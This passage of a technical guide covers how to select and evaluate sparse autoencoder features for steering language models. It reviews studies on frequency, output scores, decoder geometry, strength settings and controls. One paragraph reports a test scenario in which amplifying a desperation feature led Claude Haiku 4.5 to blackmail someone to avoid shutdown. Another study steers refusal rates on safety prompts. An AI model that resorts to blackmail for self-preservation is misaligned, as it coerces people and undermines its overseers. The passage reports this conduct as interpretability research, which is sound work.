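| Conscientiousness, layer 23 | 88.4% | 9.6% | 78.8 | None visible |
| Extraversion, layer 14 | 93.4% | 25.8% | 67.6 | Strong |

The feature that steers best has the smallest difference and the smallest ratio. These are selected cases, but a larger check gave a similar result. Three psychologists reviewed steered outputs for 723 candidates and judged that only 138 (19%) shifted the trait clearly and coherently.

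The features that pass can work well. On a personality questionnaire, steering with an extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted answers from 45% to 66%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 40%. The chosen openness feature had a much weaker effect. Steering with it raised the share of open answers from 52% to 54%, and steering in the opposite direction left it at 52%.

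One of the successful features probably summarizes a sentence at its end, though its strongest examples alone would suggest a formatting feature. In high-conscientiousness sentences, 86% of its strongest activations fall on periods. But in the paraphrased set, it fired in 349 of the 500 high-trait sentences and only 20 of the low-trait ones, which presumably end in periods just as often. Comparing matched texts reveals this difference, which can't be seen from the feature's overall frequency or the token it fires on most strongly.

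### Frequency as a predictor of side effects

None of this tests whether rare features steer better than frequent ones. The closest evidence comes from Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, a study of 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, always with a strength of 1, and measured two kinds of side effect:

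- **Stability** is how consistently the feature changes the next-token scores in the same direction from one passage to another.
- **Collateral** is how many features in a later layer's SAE change noticeably. For some comparisons, Duan divides it by the size of the effect on the scores.

Duan then tried to predict these results with a linear model based on statistics available before steering, and checked the predictions on features left out of the fit. Frequency alone was nearly useless as a predictor. Its rank correlation with the results, averaged over eight measures of side effects, was about 0.07 in GPT-2 small, 0.05 in Pythia and 0.01 in Gemma.

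Correlations were much higher with a broader set of statistics, which included the geometry of the decoder directions, how many other features fire alongside the feature, and the feature's direct effect on next-token scores. They averaged 0.46, 0.47 and 0.21 in the same three models. The gain over frequency alone ranged from 0.19 in Gemma to 0.45 in Llama.

This is good evidence against using frequency to predict side effects, but it doesn't cover the rarest and most common features, where frequency might matter most. Duan excluded features that almost never fire or almost always fire. He also counted firings only at the last token of each of 2,048 passages, so the lowest frequency he could measure was about 0.05%. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would usually not have shown up. The sampled Llama features fire on 1.7% of tokens on average, about 11 times the average for an SAE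 of that width and sparsity.

A linear model with frequency as its only input can only rank features from rare to frequent or the reverse, so it would also largely miss an optimum at intermediate frequencies. In addition, a feature with few side effects does not necessarily produce the wanted behavior. For example, steering along a direction that later layers don't use would cause very few side effects, but it would also do little to produce that behavior.

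The best single predictor of a feature's steering results differs between language models. In GPT-2 small, it is how crowded the decoder directions around the feature are, while in Gemma it is the length of the feature's encoder row. A new SAE therefore needs its own predictive model, and training one requires first steering with a few hundred features.

Duan also used the predictions to pick features, then tested those features on new passages. In GPT-2 small, the features with the best predictions were more stable than those with the worst and caused less collateral relative to their effect. In Llama, only collateral improved, from 0.28 to 0.21 downstream features per unit of effect. In Gemma, collateral improved only very slightly, and stability did not improve.

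### Input scores and output scores

A more direct approach is to switch a feature on and see whether the model produces the expected words. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines two scores for this purpose. Both start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most, which are found by multiplying that direction by the unembedding matrix.

The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it points towards most strongly. It is high for a feature that fires on "primary" and also points towards "primary".

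The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as the next token. If its probability is $p$ and its rank is $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the score is

$$S_{out} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

minus the same quantity without steering. On a neutral prompt the subtracted part is close to zero, so one run of the model per feature is enough. A score near 1 means that the model is almost certain to produce one of the expected tokens next.

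Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers after that, and in the last third the initial pattern reversed. The few features that scored highly on both often promoted words that tend to follow their main token. For example, steering with a feature for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

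Filtering features by output score improved steering. Without a filter, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens expected from the feature. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, this rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Among later layers alone, the average still rose from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so depth alone does not explain the improvement.

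Part of this gain is built in, since the score and the test both look for the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, offers a more independent test. There, a language model rates whether the text contains the target concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
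| SAE features, as published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as published by AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering features, measured against the published scores. Against their own unfiltered run, which is a fairer comparison, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Some of this gain may come from removing harder concepts, since AxBench assigns one feature to each concept and dropping a feature also drops its concept. The filter still helps identify features that are unlikely to work, but it does not supply better ones.

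Neither score uses activation frequency, and a frequency ceiling can remove features with high output scores. The alphabet features in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B are a likely example. One of them fires on 16% of tokens, so a ceiling would remove it. It also strongly affects tokens that start with R, so if it promotes them, it would probably get a high output score.

The output score is less suitable when the steering target has no typical words. For example, a feature that makes the model check its answers might act through many later layers and promote no particular token on a neutral prompt. A fixed cut-off would also reject nearly every feature in early layers, where most output scores are near zero.

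### Crowded decoder directions and the cost of steering

Computing output scores requires running the model for every feature, whereas decoder directions are available without running it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether these directions predict how strongly a feature must be steered. They tried coefficients up to 20 and defined a feature's steering cost as the smallest coefficient that raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

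Their selection combined two of the methods above. They first ranked features by how much more often each fired on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and kept the top 300. Then they discarded those that barely changed the model's output. For each remaining feature, they calculated neighbor density, the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest others.

| Model and layer | Depth | Features that never reached the threshold | Median cost of the rest | Correlation of cost with neighbor density |
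|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% | 3 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% | 3 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% | 3 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% | 5 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0% | 5 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0% | 5 | −0.22 |

Within each model, steering was harder at the deeper layer. The medians understate this difference because they leave out the features that never reached the threshold. Khan and colleagues excluded layer 24 of the 2B model, which is 92% of the way through the model, from their main analysis because steering there made too much of the output incoherent.

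The negative correlations mean that features in crowded neighborhoods needed a smaller push. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering such a feature also steers its neighbors. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ times one of them also moves the residual stream by $\alpha c$ along the other. With $\alpha = 5$ and $c = 0.6$, that movement is 3. If the neighbors also promote refusal, these extra movements add to the effect.

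The same mechanism should make steering with crowded features less precise, and Duan's results support this. In GPT-2 small, features in crowded neighborhoods disturbed more downstream features (correlation 0.47). In Pythia, the effects of crowded features varied more between passages. Features with a low steering cost may therefore have more side effects, although neither study measured both on the same features.

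A serious weakness of the trade-off estimates is that Khan and colleagues detected refusals with a keyword classifier that found only 57.5% of them. If it misses the same share everywhere, a measured rise of 10 points corresponds to a true rise of about 17. They conclude that the true trade-offs are less severe and the true correlations probably stronger. That is plausible if the misses are random. But if some features produce soft refusals that the keywords miss and others produce stock phrases that they catch, the errors could distort the ranking in either direction.

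The coefficients also look oddly small. In two examples from Gemma 2, Soo and colleagues found that vectors of length 1 worked best at strengths of 80 and 120, so the two studies may use different units. The geometry is safer for deciding which features to try first than for setting the strength. Khan and colleagues found that it helps to rank features but explains almost none of the variation in the size of the cost. In Qwen3-8B, it predicted only whether a feature could reach the threshold.

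Once a feature works for steering, its nearest decoder neighbors are also worth testing, because a wide SAE may have split the concept among them. Khan and colleagues did not test this way of selecting features. Neighbors can also represent related concepts that the experimenter does not want, so each one needs its own test.

### Looking at what a feature connects to

Some features look alike by every measure discussed so far but behave differently when steered. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, compares two features from a cross-layer transcoder. Both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When the model was asked for the color of grass, suppressing one feature changed its answer from green to red, but suppressing the other did not.

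The two features feed into different later features. The one that had no effect on the answer connects mainly to features for hexadecimal color codes, while the effective one connects mainly to features for naming colors, including one that makes the model say "green". When the question instead asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to the code for blue. So a feature that has no effect on one prompt may still work on another.

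To find these connections, Goel and colleagues measure how strongly one feature's output feeds into another's input and weight the result by how the two fire together, using joint firing counts for each pair of features.

They then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group using different kinds of information. In the table, a score of 0 means that the effective feature always came first, and random guessing would score 0.5.

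| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The example texts alone were barely better than guessing, which suggests that they are a poor basis for selecting features. Downstream features improved the result from 0.457 to 0.381, but the test included only ten groups. If the groups count about equally, moving the right feature from last place to near the top in a single group would improve the result by at least as much.

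Goel and colleagues also examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. That feature was the only one that led the model to blackmail when amplified.

### A selection procedure

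The cheap checks should come first, so that only a few features need full steering tests.

1. **Write matched texts.** Use at least a few hundred pairs that differ only in the target, and put some aside for later checks.
2. **Count firings per token.** Leave out BOS and padding tokens, and drop features that are most active on the BOS token.
3. **Shortlist by contrast.** Require at least 30 firings on task text and a ratio of at least 3, then take the best 50 features by difference and the best 50 by ratio.
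4. **Apply a frequency ceiling only to narrow topics.** Start at two to three times L0 divided by width, measured on general text. For grammar, style or strategy, skip this step.
5. **Test the effect on the output.** In the second half of the model, calculate output scores and drop features below 0.01. Across all layers of Gemma 2, this cut-off removes about 60% of random features, but the share is probably lower in the second half, where more features have high output scores. For early layers, or targets without typical words, generate a few short continuations instead.
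6. **Put the remaining features in order.** Where downstream connections are available, use them to separate features that look alike. Crowded decoder directions may need a smaller push, but isolated ones may have fewer side effects.
7. **Steer with the best 10 to 20.** Try each one on the prompts that matter, at several strengths.

The number in the last step depends on how often candidates fail. If 19% work, as in the review by the three psychologists, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates works is $1 - 0.81^n$. This is 65% for five candidates, 88% for ten and 99% for twenty. The output test in step 5 should improve these odds, but they would be lower for a target that the SAE represents poorly.

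## Applying the steering and checking the result

Activation frequency poorly predicts which features will steer well, but it largely determines what each kind of intervention does. Removing a feature changes only the tokens on which it fires, while adding its decoder direction changes every token. Frequency also affects how reliably an experimenter can set the steering strength and which controls give a fair comparison.

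### How many tokens each intervention changes

The table compares two features, one that fires on 0.01% of tokens and another that fires on 30%. For each feature, it gives the average number of tokens whose vector each intervention changes directly when a model generates 500 tokens.

| Intervention | Feature at 0.01% | Feature at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | 0.05 | 150 |
| Multiply its activation by a constant | 0.05 | 150 |
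| Add its decoder direction | 500 | 500 |
| Clamp it to a high value | 500 | 500 |

The rare feature has about a 95% chance of not firing at all in 500 tokens. If it doesn't fire, removing it or multiplying its activation won't change the text, because the activation is already zero.

These numbers count only direct changes. A changed vector also influences later tokens through attention, and one different word can redirect the rest of the text. The numbers are also accurate only if the features fire at the measured frequencies in the text being generated. If the rare feature represents tax law and the prompt is about tax law, the feature might fire on 5% of tokens, and removing it would then change 25 of the 500.

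Steering with a rare feature can therefore amplify its topic well, even if removing the feature has no effect on ordinary text. A fair test of removal needs a prompt that calls for the concept. Ronge and colleagues used such a prompt when they suppressed a coffee feature in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt asks for part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The unsteered model answered "100% Arabica coffee", while the steered model described a generic health product that was "100% natural".

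Constant addition has the opposite problem, because it activates a rare feature on tokens where it almost never fires. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, adding its usual strength to every token multiplies its total activation by about $1 + 1/p$. The factor is 4.3 for the feature at 30% and about 10,000 for the one at 0.01%. A tax-law feature would then be active on every token, including commas, which rarely if ever happened in training.

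Experimenters can limit this by steering fewer tokens. *CorrSteer* (2025) adds its vectors only from the last prompt token onwards, whereas Soo and colleagues add theirs at every token.

Clamping a feature to strengthen it can instead weaken it on the BOS token. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labeled as tracking monetary values had an activation of 156 on that token. Clamping it to 20 would raise it by 20 wherever it was off but lower it by 136 on the BOS token.

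### Pushing a dense feature down

"Suppressing" a feature can mean removing it or subtracting its direction. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, uses the word to mean subtraction, with a negative $\alpha$ in $h' = h + \alpha d$. The difference matters a lot for dense features, because most have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction, and subtracting one direction moves the activation toward the other.

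Let feature A have the direction $d$ and its partner B the direction $-d$. Subtracting $10d$ is then the same as adding 10 times B's direction:

| Before | After removing A | After subtracting $10d$ |
|---|---|---|
| A active at 6 | Both off | B at about 4 |
| Both off | Both off | B at about 10 |
| B active at 5 | B at 5 | B at about 15 |

If A fires on 30% of tokens, subtracting it also affects the other 70%, where A has no activation to remove. Most of the effect may therefore come from amplifying B. With a context-binding pair, for example, suppressing the feature for one of a text's ideas could bring back the other idea instead of producing neutral text.

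This is easy to check by running the same prompts three times: with A removed, with A's direction subtracted, and with B's direction added. If the last two runs look alike and the first does not, the apparent suppression of A is really amplification of B.

### Setting the strength

A steering coefficient is only meaningful relative to the length of the vectors it changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual-stream vector at layer 19 or 20 in three instruction-tuned models. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a vector of length 100 therefore means adding about 6% of the residual-stream vector's length in Qwen, 13% in Gemma and nearly three times its length in Llama.

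Many experimenters instead use multiples of the feature's highest observed activation, as Templeton and colleagues did for the Golden Gate Bridge. For a rare feature, that maximum depends heavily on the size of the sample. If the activations of a firing feature follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the expected maximum of $n$ independent firings is

$$m\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right) \approx m(\ln n + 0.58)$$

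| Sample | Maximum of the feature at 0.01% | Maximum of the feature at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | $2.9m$ (10 firings) | $10.9m$ (30,000 firings) |
| 10 million tokens | $7.5m$ (1,000 firings) | $15.5m$ (3 million firings) |

Steering at "three times the maximum" would mean about $9m$ or $22m$ for the rare feature, depending on the sample, and $33m$ or $46m$ for the dense one, a much smaller relative difference. Real activations may not be exponential, but any distribution with a long tail causes the same problem. The problem is worse when firings cluster, because ten firings from one document are almost like a single observation.

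The BOS token can distort the maximum even more. Ronge and colleagues list features that activate at 100 to 245 on this token, which can be orders of magnitude above their activation on normal text. If such a feature never exceeds 5 on normal text, including the BOS token in the maximum could make the push 20 to 50 times too strong. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) avoids this by leaving out the first position.

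There are several alternatives to the feature's own maximum:

- Arad and colleagues use multiples of the highest activation of any feature on the prompt. This works even for a feature with hardly any recorded firings, but the BOS token could still dominate if it is included.
- *CorrSteer* uses the feature's average activation over samples in which the model succeeded at the task. If the feature is inactive in most of those samples, the zeros make the coefficient small.
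- *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) averages only nonzero activations, and uses the result to carry a strength over from one model to another.
- *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares a fixed strength with one scaled to the size of the residual stream. Scaling gave the best average rating from a language-model judge, but a fixed strength often produced more large changes.

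Even with these rules, it is necessary to try a range of strengths, because features differ in how much steering they need and how much they can be steered before the model's output breaks down. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, adding one times a feature's maximum activation flipped the outcome in 5% to 22% of cases for the more effective of two sets of features. Adding five times the maximum raised this to between 30% and 68%, but the output broke down in 65% to 74% of cases. Testing strengths between these two would show whether one of them gives most of the effect with less damage.

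As with the choice of layer, the strength should be chosen on different prompts from those used to measure the result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested 20 strengths from 100 to 575 for every feature, with 20 responses at each. They repeatedly chose the best strength using one part of the responses and scored it on the rest.

### Coffins, tennis and camera settings

Ronge and colleagues show why one successful example is not enough. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope features and generated 70 tokens per prompt. Some features had the effects you would expect from their labels. For example, a feature for regret and sadness made the model continue even a cheerful prompt about summer with sorrowful text.

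Another feature, at layer 29, is labeled "references to coffee" but also fires on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". Given a prompt about five people lowering something at a funeral, the unsteered model continued with "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues pushed the feature down, the model instead used related words such as "casket". The topic stayed the same while the wording changed, so the feature seems to control part of a word rather than the concept of coffee.

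A layer 18 feature has a similar fault. Its label is "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it fires on "exposure" in any sense. Steering with a coefficient of −10 made the model stop using the word in an answer about photography and write about the "way a picture looks" instead. A feature whose label names one sense of a word should therefore be tested on the other senses.

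The steered answer about photography also contains the false statement that a faster shutter makes a picture blurry. The unsteered answer contains a different error about shutter speed, that a faster shutter makes the image brighter. Without the unsteered text, a reader might attribute an ordinary error of a small model to the steering.

The effect of a tennis feature at layer 16 changed with its strength. The prompt was "My favorite sport is":

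| Coefficient | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseball |
| 1 | Soccer, later basketball |
| 2 | Tennis, later several other sports |

Steering with a coffee feature at layer 15 made the model mention coffee at a coefficient of 5. At 6 and 8, the model mentioned hot tea before coffee, and at 8 its grammar also began to get worse.

These tests are good evidence that labels can be wrong, because the activations and the steering results lead to the same conclusion. The evidence for odd effects of steering strength is weaker. Ronge and colleagues show only one sampled text for each strength, and a slight change in probabilities can change a sampled word from baseball to soccer. Measuring the probability of each sport as the next word would show whether weak steering favors soccer.

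Ronge and colleagues also describe the intervention in two ways. In the main text, they add a multiple of the feature's current activation, which would do nothing where the feature is off. In the list of settings, the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector, so they add the same vector whether or not the feature is active. The results fit the second description better, since the tennis feature changed the continuation of a prompt that does not mention tennis.

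Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that, judging by the texts on which it fired most strongly, seemed to represent disclaimers in which a model points out that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature made disclaimers less common. At a strength of 500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these texts were fully coherent, and at 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared. Testing only one strength would have missed the change of voice or made it look like the feature's only effect.

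### Few features act as one stable direction

The decoder direction is the same in every context, but later layers can turn the same push into different changes in the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much these changes vary. They removed a feature from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the resulting change in all next-token scores. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$, the average agreement over $n$ contexts is

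$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature shifts the scores in the same direction every time. A value near 0 can mean that the effects have no common pattern or that they follow several, so Hoang and colleagues also tested for simple structures such as a shared plane.

The study covered two groups of features at layer 12, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features each. One group helps the model recall facts, such as which country a city is in. The other is active when the model carries out an operation on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word.

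Of the 10,632 fact features with enough usable contexts, only 25 (about 0.2%) had effects along one stable direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects confined mostly to a few dimensions or showed weaker signs of such structure. Of the 239 features selected for operations, three acted along one direction. This makes sense because a feature that helps with copying, for example, should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

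The test is demanding because it compares the changes in all token scores, and an experimenter may care about only a few tokens. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the score for "France" by the same amount, but also causes an equally large change in the scores of other tokens, and this second change is completely different in each context. The average agreement would be only 0.5, even though the effect on "France" is perfectly reliable. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their natural strength rather than adding a large constant push, which might have more consistent effects.

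Their result therefore gives reason to expect varying side effects, but it doesn't rule out reliable control of a narrow target. It also makes a fixed vector a poor choice for operations whose correct output depends on the prompt. For other targets, the test prompts should differ in wording and subject, and the results should include how often steering failed as well as the average.

### Checking fluency and unrelated tasks

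Whether the target became more common is only part of the result, because steering can also reduce the text to repetition, as when a model repeats "coffee" 70 times. Arad and colleagues show a similar collapse. When they steered strongly with a feature that fires on "primary", the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from "primary" every time.

Automatic checks for loops and short outputs catch this kind of failure but miss subtler ones. In some conditions that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested, such checks found no broken texts, even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. Counting distinct words in texts of equal length would reveal the loss.

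Perplexity, which is low when a language model gives a text high probability, can also be misleading. It may be low for repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and may rise after a successful change of style. Human readers or a language-model judge should therefore also read a sample of the texts.

Testing a steered model on unrelated tasks shows whether steering damages its general abilities. Soo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on MMLU's multiple-choice questions while steering it toward anger, Christian evangelism or conspiracy theories. Accuracy stayed close to normal at steering strengths below 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score near zero suggests that the model no longer produced valid answers.

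The best strengths in two of the paper's examples were 80 and 120, within the range where accuracy fell. Those strengths were chosen using short open-ended texts, where lost knowledge is hard to notice. If the model needs to keep answering questions, the sweep should include questions too.

Removing a rare feature almost never harms unrelated tasks, so you can judge how precise the removal is only by measuring the damage on texts where the feature fires.

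Testing features one at a time can also miss damage that appears when they are combined. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B that seemed to relate to philosophical talk. When they suppressed any one of them, the model could still write a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tire. When they suppressed all three at the same coefficient, the model kept the sentence structure but filled it with placeholder words.

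### Choosing a fair random control

Suppressing three features together also makes the total push nearly twice as large, so the damage could come from its size alone. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared it with random directions that distorted the residual stream to the same degree. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features but in only 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the particular directions must matter. The random directions still did some harm, reducing the variety of words by about a third.

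In a removal test, the control features have to be active about as often as the removed features on the test texts. Hoang and colleagues matched their controls on both frequency and average activation. In one task, the model has to apply labels that the prompt assigns to certain words. Removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine matched controls left it at 94% on average.

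When steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activations, it changes every token regardless of how often the feature normally fires, so the size of the added vector matters more than the feature's frequency. Matching the control feature's frequency to the steered feature's is still worthwhile, because a control feature that fires on many tokens may have a counterpart pointing in the opposite direction or may affect the model's confidence on any text.

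Equal pushes can change the output by very different amounts, so some experiments match the change in the output instead. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses separate calibration data to choose, from nine coefficients, the one whose average change in the output probabilities is closest to that of the other intervention. It then keeps this coefficient fixed for the evaluation. The match holds only on average, so the effect on individual prompts can still be stronger or weaker.

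### Prompting and difference-of-means vectors

A feature can pass all these checks and still be a worse tool than a sentence in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer they tested. The benchmark's three ratings, for concept ($c$), instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), run from 0 to 2, and the final score is their harmonic mean:

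$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

This punishes one-sided success. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall.

Prompting scored highest by a wide margin. SAE features also scored lower than a difference-of-means vector, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. On the 9B model, the difference-of-means vector scored 0.32 at layer 20 and 0.16 at layer 31, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 for SAE features.

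The features that Arad and colleagues selected by output score beat both of these difference-of-means scores. But the researchers did not rerun difference-of-means, and even their unfiltered SAE features scored well above the published figures, so part of the lead may come from differences in setup.

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each feature to the tags users had given them. A feature counted as detecting a tag if it fired on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. The best cut-off was between 5% and 95%. The method therefore finds features that fire often within their topic, even if they rarely fire in general text.

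On several of the sites, SAE steering with these labels came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. It scored lower than prompting. The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because its score comes from different concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that they were easier targets and that LoRA might have improved on them too.

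Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product. On the current evidence, that is a sensible default. For someone who only wants a model to talk about baseball, prompting is the better choice. If prompting isn't an option, a difference-of-means vector from the same matched texts takes little extra work and provides a serious baseline for the SAE feature.

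### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Visible sign | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The removed feature never fired | The text is identical to the unsteered one with the same random seed | Use prompts that call for the concept |
| The push is too weak | No change, or a neighboring topic such as soccer instead of tennis | Raise the strength and sample more texts |
| The push is too strong | Repeated words or broken grammar | Lower the strength |
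| The BOS token inflated the maximum | The text breaks down even at the lowest multiple | Recompute the maximum without the BOS token |
| The output has lost variety | No loops, but far fewer distinct words | Lower the strength and count distinct words |
| The feature tracks a word or spelling | Synonyms survive, and other senses of the word disappear | Correct the label or choose another feature |
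| An opposite partner took over | Suppression brings in a new topic or style | Compare with plain removal |
| The effect reverses with strength | The target becomes rarer as the push grows | Test the whole range of strengths |
| The effect depends on the context | Some prompts work and similar ones fail | Test more varied prompts, or steer only where it works |
| Any disturbance has the same effect | Matched random features do as well | Drop the feature |
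| The push damages other abilities | Placeholder words in recipes, or falling benchmark scores | Lower the strength or steer fewer tokens |
| A simpler method works better | Prompting scores higher on the same test prompts | Use the prompt |
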